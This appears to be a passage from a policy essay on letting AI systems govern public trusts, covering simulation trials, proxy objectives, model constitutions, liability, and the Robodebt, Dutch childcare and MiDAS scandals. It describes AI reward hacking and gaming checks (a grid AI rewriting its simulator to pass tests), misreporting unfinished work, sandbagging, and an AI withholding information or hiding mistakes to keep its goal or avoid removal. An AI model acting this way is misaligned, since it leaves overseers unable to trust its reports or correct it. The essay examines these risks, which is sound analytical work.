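The region could simulate these conditions before giving an AI a vote. Petersson's talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) explains how the operating histories of real cafés and shops can become repeatable tests. The trust could do the same with its records from the utility, the port and the steelworks. Thirty groups of experienced trustees and thirty copies of the AI would each govern the simulated region for twenty years, at one year per day.

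In the third year, every group would have to decide whether to repair the furnace or close it. A cheap repair would keep it running for five years and an expensive one for twenty, so a group that chose the cheap repair would look better at first. If a group chose closure, retired union negotiators would organise a strike at the port and bargain with the group by message. A former official, playing a minister, would privately ask for a delay until after the election. The organisers would record whether the group gave in and whether it told the public about the request.

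The flood would strike half of the groups, on a randomly chosen date. The other half would have no flood, to show whether any group had spent so much on flood defences that it neglected everything else. The organisers would also run two simple strategies for comparison, one that approved whatever the managers proposed and one that changed nothing, and an AI that beat neither should not be given a seat.

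Staff would log every hint they gave the AI, and a decision that followed a leading question would not count as the AI's own. Auditors would compare the AI's reports with its records to look for lies and deliberately poor work. Thirty clean runs would be encouraging but still consistent with serious misconduct in as many as one run in ten, so the trust would need several hundred runs to rule out much lower rates. Extra runs would cost much less than assembling more groups of trustees.

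An AI might also behave better because it recognised that it was in a simulation. The trust could therefore follow the simulation with a year in which the AI managed a small but real budget, say $2 million for port repairs. Engineers would inspect the repairs without knowing whether the AI or the usual managers had ordered each one. If the supplier replaced the model during that year, the trust would have to start the trial again.

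## Whether a trust's purpose can be written down for a machine

A twenty-year simulation needs a way to score the region at the end, and an AI governing the real region needs one too. If the trust's deed tells its trustees to "benefit the residents", that phrase doesn't assign a value to any outcome, whereas in the plan for beams and pipes every batch had a value before the computer started work. Human trustees can leave the phrase vague and argue about each case, but an AI needs either a more exact goal or a reliable way to work out what the vague one means.

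### What "benefit the residents" leaves open

The deed does not specify which residents should benefit. Suppose the trust has $100 million to spare. An equal payout would give each of the 2 million residents $50. A cut in electricity prices would help people with large houses more, and would also help factory owners who live elsewhere. Rebuilding the poorest district would give most residents nothing. The deed permits any of these, and it does not specify whether to count a child who will be born next year or a family about to move away.

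The trust's stated purpose also does not say over what period to measure benefits. A sea wall that costs $100 million now might prevent $250 million of damage in twenty years. If the trust discounts future money at 3% a year, preventing that damage is worth $138 million today, more than the wall costs, but at 6% it is worth only $78 million. Interest rates offer some guidance on which rate to use, but the choice also depends on how much present residents owe to later ones.

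How much risk a fund should take depends on its reserves and on what its payments are for. A coin toss for $120 million or nothing is worth $60 million on average, which is more than a certain $50 million. A fund with large reserves should probably take the coin toss, but one that people rely on to heat their homes should probably take the certain $50 million.

Residents could vote on how to rank payouts, jobs and clean air, but the vote might not produce a ranking. Suppose they split into three equal groups:

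| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Payouts | Jobs | Clean air |
| B | Jobs | Clean air | Payouts |
| C | Clean air | Payouts | Jobs |

Suppose two thirds of residents prefer payouts to jobs, two thirds prefer jobs to clean air, and two thirds prefer clean air to payouts. An AI that tried to follow the majority could not settle on a priority, because whichever it chose, most residents would prefer another. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw on the economist Kenneth Arrow's work to argue more generally that a society has to decide collectively which values to pursue, and that some people's values will lose. No improvement in the AI would remove this problem, which human trustees also face.

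### The skipped maintenance

A founder who wanted to avoid these arguments might score the AI on the yearly payout per resident. This is a proxy objective, like the café manager's target of less waste. Auditors can check it, residents understand it, and a trust that pays out more is often doing well.

Suppose the trust's plants need $120 million of maintenance this year. If the AI skips it, the trust can pay each resident $60 more, but the annual chance of a breakdown that costs $900 million rises from 2% to 20%.

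| | With maintenance | Without maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | $120 million | $0 |
| Chance of a breakdown | 2% | 20% |
| Expected cost of a breakdown | $18 million | $180 million |
| Expected total cost | $138 million | $180 million |

Skipping the work saves $120 million and adds $162 million to the expected cost of breakdowns. The AI's score goes up, but the residents lose an expected $42 million, or $21 each.

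Nothing breaks in four years out of five, and the decision then looks like good management. If the AI skipped the work every year and the risk stayed at 20%, residents who ran a three-year trial would have a 51% chance of seeing the bigger payments and no breakdown.

This can happen without the AI deceiving anyone. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues that optimising an incomplete criterion can be enough, and that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in it. A crude system might cancel all maintenance, which any engineer would notice, while a more capable one might cancel only the inspections that nobody confirms have taken place.

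The founder could repair the score by subtracting the expected cost of breakdowns, but the result would then depend on who estimates the risk. Skipping maintenance would raise the score whenever the estimated chance of a breakdown without it is below about 15.3%, so an estimate of 15% instead of 20% would be enough to justify skipping it. Scoring the AI over ten years would also help, because an AI that skipped maintenance would have only about an 11% chance of avoiding a breakdown for that long. But residents would have to wait ten years for the result, and the AI would still have no incentive to prevent a dam failure in the twelfth year.

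### Rewarding only what is measurable

Employers had this problem long before programmers did. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the test did not measure.

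One of the two economists' models closely resembles the maintenance example. A worker divides time between producing goods and maintaining the employer's equipment. The employer can measure output but not maintenance. If the employer pays any commission on output, the worker spends all the time producing. When both tasks are important enough, the best contract therefore pays a fixed wage with no commission.

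This works under the model's assumption that people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. The answer changes if the worker owns the equipment, since a careless owner bears the loss. Holmstrom and Milgrom find support for this in fast food. A franchisee who runs a restaurant pays at most 10% of sales in royalties and keeps the rest, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically gets no incentive pay.

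A public trust can't make its AI the owner, because then the assets would no longer belong to the public. It could instead choose not to score the AI on payouts, which would be like paying a manager a fixed wage. Whether that would work depends on how the AI behaves when nobody scores it. A system trained only to raise payouts would have no other reason to maintain a turbine. A language model has learned much more than that, and might do the job properly if the trust simply asked it to.

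Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work differently. In their model, it is best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to somebody else. The trust could give its engineers a separate maintenance budget that the AI doesn't control, and let the AI try to earn as much as possible from the rest. The engineers would also need the power to stop a machine, or the AI could wear out the equipment faster than they could repair it.

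### Incomplete contracts

Writing a longer deed would not solve the founder's problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why nobody can write a complete contract, which would set out what the agent should get for every action in every circumstance. People can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

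They argue that the goals people give to AI are incomplete for much the same reasons, so mistakes in them are routine and largely unavoidable. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game. The system learned to score highly by circling around the targets and never finished the race.

People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a company pays a mover for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the mover walks around it, knowing that anyone who breaks it would be blamed, billed or fired. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. An AI running a trust might neglect maintenance in the same way if the trust's written purpose didn't mention it, whereas a human trustee would know that "benefit the residents" does not permit running the power station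 until it fails.

Adding "do not break vases" to the robot's instructions would not be enough. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need at once, or the vase might be sacred to those same people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want an AI that can find out which norms apply, as the mover does, rather than one in which designers have installed one community's norms.

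### When a partial objective destroys what it omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when leaving something out of an AI's goal does serious harm. In its model, people care about several things, but the AI's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point the AI can get more of one thing only by giving up another.

Their example of a system that recommends videos can be adapted to the region. Residents care about payouts, jobs, clean air and equipment in good condition. Each has a score of zero or more, and the total benefit is the sum of the four scores. To represent limited resources, the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100, so each extra point on a score uses up more of that limit than the last.

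| What the AI maximises | Payouts | Jobs | Clean air | Equipment | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Payouts and jobs | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Payouts only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The model produces these zeros because the AI can trade a little clean air for a higher payout as long as any is left, and its goal gives clean air no value. If the AI settles on a final state, everything the goal leaves out will be at its lowest possible level.

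That need not be a disaster, since some things that a goal leaves out may hardly matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss becomes as large as you like under these conditions:

1. The AI keeps pursuing the same incomplete goal as far as it can.
2. Pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or makes people worse off. This is typical when each extra unit of a good thing is worth less, or costs more, than the one before.
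3. Something the goal omits can fall far enough to outweigh any gain elsewhere.

If these hold, choosing a better selection of things to measure doesn't help, as long as the goal still leaves something out.

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds this theorem both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the third condition may fail, since most things can get only so bad. A power station, for example, can't get any worse once it is wrecked. It is too strong because the second condition excludes any scale of value with a worst possible outcome, and partial goals can obviously do harm on such a scale too.

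Neth proposes a different test, which compares the result with the present. Suppose the goal omits something that is now above its minimum. If the present is better than every possible state in which that thing is at its minimum, pursuing the goal to the end will leave people worse off than they are today. A crude target is therefore more dangerous for a well-run trust than for a failing one. In the example, the highest total the region can reach with one score at zero is 17.3. A region that starts with four fives has a total of 20, so it is certain to end up worse off. A badly run region that starts with four threes has a total of 12, and an AI that maximised only payouts and jobs would raise it to 14.1, even with filthy air and ruined equipment.

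Both results concern where the AI ends up, and neither tells the trust how long it has before benefit starts to fall.

### What later work adds

A goal that leaves nothing out can still measure benefits wrongly. Suppose the trust compares plans by a score that equals each plan's real benefit plus some error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that picking the plan with the highest score remains useful if real benefits produce more extreme values than errors do, but becomes useless and then harmful if the errors are more extreme. For example, if the best honest plan is worth $10 million but an accounting trick can add $100 million to a plan's score, the plan with the trick will win. An AI that searches through more plans is more likely to find such a trick.

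Small mistakes in what an AI values can matter too. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that sets two railway switches. The people who run the railway value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last makes two trains collide. An AI could agree with them exactly about the first three but value the collision at 1, and if it were powerful, it would cause the collision. Twenty switches have over a million settings, and a single error of this kind could still ruin the outcome. The paper proves that such an AI could pass a test that tolerates even one wrong value, but not that training is likely to produce such an AI.

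Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much people would have to tell an AI to make a fixed, outcome-based goal safe. In one of their examples, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its goal is based on the number of outages and on regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts part of the grid down when a sensor reading goes over a limit. The AI reduces outages by raising the limits and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes, which leaves the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

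The operators could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. Under the model's assumptions, a very capable AI would need a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. The main theorem unrealistically assumes that learning the value of one outcome teaches the AI nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the AI would usually still need an enormous amount of information, but they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. A language model's chief strength is generalising from examples, so this limited treatment of generalisation is the weakest point in applying their result to current AI.

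They also prove that a limited AI can do better than no AI, even with an imperfect goal. One way to limit an AI is to make it a "quantilizer", which picks at random from the best options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose the trust's AI ranks 1,000 budgets by payout, and the top five all skip maintenance. A maximiser would choose one of those five, while a quantilizer that drew from the top 100 would do so only 5% of the time, though its payout would be somewhat lower in most years.

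Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. The AI could leave everything its goal omits exactly as it is, or people could keep revising the goal before the damage outweighs the gain. In their model, combining the two leads to the best possible outcome. Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything, while this method requires them to know how much each omitted thing matters at every stage. A more modest rule is to stop when things start to get worse. Neth thinks this is plausible for public policy, but it would fail in the maintenance example, where things usually seem to be getting better until the power station breaks down.

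### Written principles and judgment

Much of this theory describes a machine that pursues a fixed formula. *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (Davis, 2026) gives a popular version, in which an AI-run company pursues shareholder value as relentlessly as the AI in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment makes paper clips. Defenders of AI trustees can reply that nobody would build one this way now, and that developers would instead give a language model the trust deed and ask it to do what a good trustee would do. They can add that the model would account for the need to maintain power stations without a clause about it, as a human trustee would.

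AI companies have moved towards this approach. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced a list of standalone principles for its Claude models with a long "constitution" that explains the reasons behind its principles. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to show good judgment in new situations, models need to apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on Claude's behaviour, and wants other training and instructions to be consistent with both its letter and its spirit.

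OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Faithfulness comes first, but it does not mean literal obedience. In one example, retold in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), someone asks the model to compare job offers. The model may consider the person's earlier mention of wanting predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. An AI trustee could likewise state its assumption that residents prefer a steady payout to a larger, riskier one, and let them correct it.

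This solves much of the vase problem and is a large advance on the boat that went in circles. A current model that read "benefit the residents" would be unlikely to conclude that it should let the equipment fall apart, and it could ask if the deed were unclear.

OpenAI's Model Spec does not settle how to weigh jobs against clean air. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi points out that its five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases. A trust's deed also leaves such conflicts unsettled, and if the model settles them, its developer's unnamed staff may be the ones who decide how much a job is worth.

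A trust's deed would rank below the AI supplier's own written principles, which the supplier can change. OpenAI, for example, sets limits in its Model Spec, application developers work within them, and users work within the limits set by both. OpenAI published one version of the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 and the next on 29 October, while a founder may expect a deed to last a century. The legal scholar Yuval Shany notes that Anthropic's constitution generally puts the company's own interests above those of users and operators, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Human trustees who put another company's interests above their beneficiaries' would breach the duty of loyalty.

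The October revision made controlling side effects a "user-level" principle, which users can explicitly override. If the trust's managers counted as users, they might be able to tell the AI to ignore a budget's effect on the equipment. A trust also can't assume that a supplier's published principles apply to the model it buys, since Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mentions models for specialised uses that don't fully fit the document.

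A model may also fail to follow a principle after it has been written down. If a developer trains the model by rewarding answers that appear to comply, the reward is itself a proxy for compliance. Marklund and colleagues expressly include rewards derived from a constitution in their argument. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. A trustee with those habits might understand why maintenance matters and still report a half-finished inspection as complete.

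### Outdated purposes and cy-près

Even a purpose that everyone understands can go out of date. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery and to help people who had escaped from it. Slavery had ended by the time Massachusetts's highest court ruled on his will in Jackson v. Phillips (1867), so the court directed the money to the education of freed people and to poor Black residents of the Boston area.

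The court used a power called cy-près, from an old French phrase that means roughly "as near as possible". When a charitable purpose becomes impossible, impracticable or unlawful, a court can redirect the money to a similar one. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most US states have adopted, adds purposes that have become wasteful. English law goes further and allows a change when the original purpose is no longer a suitable and effective way to use the money, judged by the spirit of the gift and by present social and economic conditions. (Cy-près changes what a trust is for. The power to excuse trustees from buying Imperial Russian bonds only changes how they pursue it.)

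Courts don't redirect a trust merely because its money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck left oil shares for charitable purposes in Marin County, one of the richest parts of California, and the shares then rose enormously. The foundation managing the trust wanted to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. In 1986 a court refused, because Marin still had charitable needs that the money could meet.

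Such a limit would be especially useful with an AI trustee, which could probably think of a better use for the money every day. Suppose the founder's deed requires the trust to keep the blast furnace running to provide jobs, and eventually nobody will buy steel made with coal. The AI would then have good grounds to ask for a change, whereas a calculation that malaria nets do more good than steelworks would not be enough.

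The AI should be able to ask whether the trust's purpose is obsolete, but it should not decide. A trustee with that power can escape any purpose it finds difficult, much as Samruk-Kazyna deleted the goals it had missed. The AI's supplier should not decide either, though it could change the purpose in practice, perhaps without noticing, by releasing a model that interprets "benefit" differently.

A court is the natural choice to revise a charity's purpose, since it has no stake in the outcome and must give public reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people sometimes deliberately leave gaps in a contract, expecting a third party with better information to fill them later. But a court would depend on the AI for much of its information about the trust. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also warn that an AI that expects people to rewrite its goal may withhold information to keep the old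 one. The court should therefore also hear from engineers and residents, and a public official should be able to apply for a change even if the AI opposes it.

The residents' elected representatives have a better claim than a judge to choose a new purpose for the fund that belongs to the region's residents, because there are no founder's wishes to follow. A private trust with a non-charitable purpose may fall outside cy-près altogether, so its deed should name who can amend it.

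If a court changed the trust's purpose, the AI would also have to start following the new one. A human trustee reads the court's order and obeys it or faces removal. An AI that works from a written deed might need only a new deed, but one that learned its goal from years of training on payouts would need retraining, then tests to check that the new purpose had replaced the old.

### One purpose or many

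A founder who can't write one good purpose could write several modest ones and give each to a different trust. Jacobin defends purpose trusts partly on the grounds that they would let different priorities and visions for AI coexist. It also argues that a large government stake would be unlikely to produce good results, given the state of American democracy. The argument for several trusts also applies to industry. One trust could own the utility and aim for cheap, reliable power, another could own the port and aim to increase trade, and a third could own the steelworks and aim to keep people in work.

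Narrower purposes are easier to state and check, and a bad one does less damage. Suppose any AI trustee has a 10% chance of badly misreading its purpose. A single trust would have a 10% chance of mismanaging everything. With four trusts of equal size splitting the industry and making unrelated mistakes, there is a 34% chance that at least one badly misreads its purpose, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance that all four do. The expected loss is the same, but the region would nearly always have a well-run trust to learn from. Most of this advantage disappears if all four use the same model.

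The disadvantage is that a narrow purpose leaves out more of a decision's effects, which can change the decision. On the earlier figures, closing the furnace would save the steelworks $60 million a year and cost the port and the utility $35 million. Suppose everyone agrees that keeping each of the 500 jobs is worth $80,000 a year, or $40 million in all. A single trust that owned all three companies would gain only $25 million by closing the furnace, so it would keep it open. A separate steelworks trust that weighed jobs against its own accounts would gain the full $60 million, so it would close the furnace.

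The trusts could bargain over the furnace. The steelworks would need just over $20 million a year to keep it open, and the port and the utility would gain by paying anything up to $35 million. But each would prefer the other to pay, and neither would pay for the cleaner air that closure might bring to people living nearby. Nobody would bargain for a purpose that no trust holds, so the region would also need a trust for clean air, or a law that protected the air from the other trusts.

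## Who answers when an algorithm harms the public

Dividing industry among several trusts limits the damage from a bad decision, but somebody still has to answer for it. Suppose a region's AI trustee misreads a $40 million repair estimate as $400 million and closes the furnace. By the time an engineer notices the error, a demolition crew has taken the furnace apart, 500 people have lost their jobs and the trust has lost $60 million. If seven human trustees had made this mistake, residents would know whom to question and sue.

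### The parts of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing documents is not enough to make an actor accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine them. Consulting residents beforehand is not enough either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

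An AI trustee could explain itself if its deed required it to report to a particular forum, such as a committee of residents' representatives. It could write a report on the furnace in minutes, and the report would show the wrong figure.

An AI might be easier to question than a human trustee, because it could answer every resident who wrote to it, where a trustee might only spend an afternoon with the committee. But it might give different residents different answers, or infer a plausible reason from the file, as someone who joined the board later would. If the supplier had replaced the model since the closure, the committee would be questioning a different system, so the trust would have to keep the old model and its records for as long as anyone could bring a claim.

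Judging the decision would be no harder than usual, since any engineer can read the estimate. The difficulty is with consequences, which Bovens considers essential because they distinguish being held to account from merely supplying information. Consequences can be informal and needn't come from the forum itself. An ombudsman usually can't punish anyone, but parliament can act on the ombudsman's report, and bad publicity alone can end an official's career, which an AI doesn't have. If nothing could happen to the AI, it would only be supplying information, and somebody else would have to be accountable for the closure.

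### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that there may be no person to hold responsible when an algorithm causes harm. In his account, people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do. The owner of an ordinary machine can learn from its instructions how it will behave, so control passes from the maker to the owner. A candle's owner is responsible if it burns down a house, but its maker is responsible if it explodes.

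A machine that learns doesn't fit this arrangement, because its behaviour depends partly on what happens to it after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this and the owner did not choose it. Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the work. This creates a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine made the decision.

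The furnace case seems to fit. The engineers who trained the AI had never heard of the steelworks, and the officials who appointed it could not have known it would misread this particular number.

But Matthias's argument is weaker for a trust than for a lift. He says human supervision is often impossible because the machine is too fast, knows more than its operator, or works where no expert is available. One example is a cancer test for remote areas, which would be pointless if a specialist had to confirm every result. A governing body that makes 80 decisions a year has time to ask an engineer to check a repair estimate. If the region decided not to pay for an engineer, humans controlled that decision.

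Matthias also concedes that a maker might be responsible for selling a lift without warning buyers of its dangers. By the same reasoning, officials who knew the AI sometimes misread figures but still let it order a demolition unchecked took a risk with other people's jobs. They are to blame for that even though they couldn't know which figure it would misread.

A smaller gap would remain if the officials had tested the AI thoroughly and paid for the checks, but it still failed in a way nobody had seen before. This also happens without AI. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost, as it does with many accidents through taxes and insurance.

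### Liability without fault

The law often makes people pay for harm even when they did nothing wrong, though Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. Manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they took every precaution. A revised EU directive applies this rule to software, including AI, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries and property damage but not purely financial losses, so it could help a worker injured by a faulty control system, but not one who lost a job because an AI misread an estimate.

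An employer's liability generally depends on an employee having done something wrong, and the law does not treat software as an employee or as a person who can commit a wrong. Australia's Robodebt litigation shows where this could matter. It included a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires an official who knew the conduct was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and who had a similar attitude to the likely harm. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the claimants would have argued that the state was liable for its officials because they were its employees. If an AI had designed and approved the scheme, there might have been no official with the necessary state of mind.

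The claimants also sued for unjust enrichment, to recover money the government had no right to take. That claim did not depend on what any official knew, so it would have worked equally well against an agency run by an AI. For claims that do depend on knowledge, a legislature could narrow the gap, for example by treating a trust as knowing whatever its AI had on file.

*¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?*, an Argentine commentary from iProfesional on automated companies, argues that the law has long accepted limited liability, but never that nobody is responsible for what a company does. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) proposes criteria for holding machines themselves responsible in a purely legal sense. Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. Tackling a large supplier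 would be more useful to the region because, unlike a machine, it has money to pay compensation.

### Sanctions for people and for an AI

A human trustee who breaches a duty can be removed from office, made to repay the loss and banned from similar posts. A dishonest trustee can also go to prison, for up to ten years in England if the crime is fraud by abuse of position. Honest mistakes have milder consequences, and an English court can excuse a trustee who acted honestly and reasonably. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins points out that company law has always relied on such threats to the people behind a company, which is why Harari objected to companies with no people behind them.

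| Sanction | Effect on a human trustee | Effect on an AI trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Costs the trustee status and perhaps income | Prevents a repeat if the replacement is different |
| Repayment | Costs the trustee money | None, unless somebody else supplies the money |
| Disqualification | Keeps the trustee out of similar posts | Works only if it covers copies of the same model |
| Prison | Takes away the trustee's liberty | No equivalent |

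Removal is the most useful of these for an AI because it protects the trust whether or not the AI minds, though replacing the AI with a copy of itself would achieve nothing. The threat of removal could backfire, since an AI that wanted to keep running would have a reason to hide its mistakes, as does a human trustee who wants to stay.

Disqualification should apply to every installation of the model. If 200 trusts used the model that misread the estimate, a regulator could suspend it at all of them until the supplier had found the fault and shown that the correction worked. The supplier would lose far more from that than from one cancelled contract, which would give it a strong reason to look for such faults beforehand. But all 200 trusts would need a replacement immediately.

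If the trustee were a company controlled by an AI, and the company had $1 million, it could repay only a sixtieth of the $60 million loss. A regulator could require the company to hold $60 million in reserve, but whoever provided the reserve would want a return, and the trust would probably pay for that return in fees.

Insurance would be cheaper. If the chance of a $60 million mistake were 1% a year, the expected loss would be $600,000 a year, and an insurer might charge $1 million. The insurer would want to test the AI before covering it. But it would have little history to estimate the risk from, and the mistakes might not be independent. An insurer covering 100 trusts would expect one claim a year. If they all used the same model and it misread the same kind of document everywhere, the insurer could face 100 claims at once, worth $6 billion.

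Reserves and insurance will not deter mistakes unless someone who could have prevented them loses money. If the trust absorbs the loss, each of its 2 million residents is $30 worse off and whoever made the mistake pays nothing. A contract could make the supplier pay the first $10 million of any loss its model causes by misreading a document. The trust could also have a human guarantor, like the jointly liable committee in Kargieman's proposal for Argentina.

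A guarantor needs the power to block decisions as well as liability for them. Someone who owed $60 million for decisions they could not stop would be a scapegoat, and few people with substantial assets would take the job. The trust might end up hiring the sort of director LoPucki describes, who lends a name and takes orders. It would be fairer to let the guarantor block any decision worth more than $20 million until an engineer had confirmed the figures, and to make the guarantor liable for failing to request that confirmation.

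A court could still imprison a manager who used an AI to steal from the trust, but it could not imprison the AI. How much this limit would hurt the public depends partly on how often people face such sanctions now. Public agencies that have harmed people through automated systems offer some evidence.

### Robodebt

The Australian government ran Robodebt, the debt-collection system in Lazar's example, from 2015 to 2019. The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. The system took the income that employers reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly across the fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months, lost the job and claimed benefits for the next six. The system would record an income of A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing, and could bill them for benefits that had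 been paid correctly.

Government staff had reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for details. From September 2016, the system sent 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to disprove its figures. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the agency's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. Those who didn't reply could receive a debt and a 10% penalty. These details come from the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

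The same overview lists the warnings that officials ignored. In late 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging might be unlawful, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting a suicide and debts that were plainly wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and accepted the departments' assurances. Its report did not question the scheme's legality, and ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The agency corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish the decisions. In August 2018 an outside law firm said in draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but officials did not act on it. The government stopped raising debts on averaging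 alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General reached the same conclusion.

Through Robodebt, an automated debt-recovery scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It agreed to refund the money and paid a further A$112 million to settle a class action. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge who approved the settlement saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

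The royal commission then obtained documents supporting a claim that officials had known or been reckless. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. It includes A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Many can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or try to prove a larger loss. Services Australia expects the individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

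Few people faced personal consequences for Robodebt. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. One misled another department in 2015, and the other misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence, and criminal courts could not use some of their key admissions. It cleared Scott Morrison, who initiated the scheme as a minister and later became prime minister, as SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports.

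### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. For more than a decade, until 2019, it treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. It interpreted the law as requiring them to repay the whole allowance, not just the disputed part. A parent who could not prove €500 of childcare costs might have to repay €15,000.

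From 2013, a model trained on past cases helped choose which applications to investigate. For years, one factor it used was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications it scored as risky, but the model did not show them the reasons for a score.

In March 2017 a legal adviser at the tax authority wrote that the authority had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. The national ombudsman criticised its treatment of them that August. The country's highest administrative court still accepted the demands for full repayment until October 2019. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), published in December 2020, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election that March.

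About 69,000 parents applied for redress, and officials had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025, according to the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal. Parents the government recognises as victims receive at least €30,000. The average payment is about €40,400, and the total had passed €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to government answers published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026). These figures imply about 42,000 recognised victims. Some parents can also claim for further losses, and another 286 did so in April and May 2026, according to a letter in the Officiële bekendmakingen.

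### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which checked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it could spread a worker's earnings evenly over weeks in which the worker had earned nothing. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people stopped checking once their benefits ended. If the claimant didn't answer in time, the system could issue a fraud finding without any staff reviewing the case. The state then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

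The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. It later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that about 93% were wrong. Including cases in which staff had played some part, the agency falsely accused about 40,000 people. The state refunded about $21 million, but victims who wanted damages first had to establish that they could sue the state. They filed their case in 2015, and Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in their favour in July 2022. The state settled that October for $20 million.

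### Scale, proof and ignored warnings

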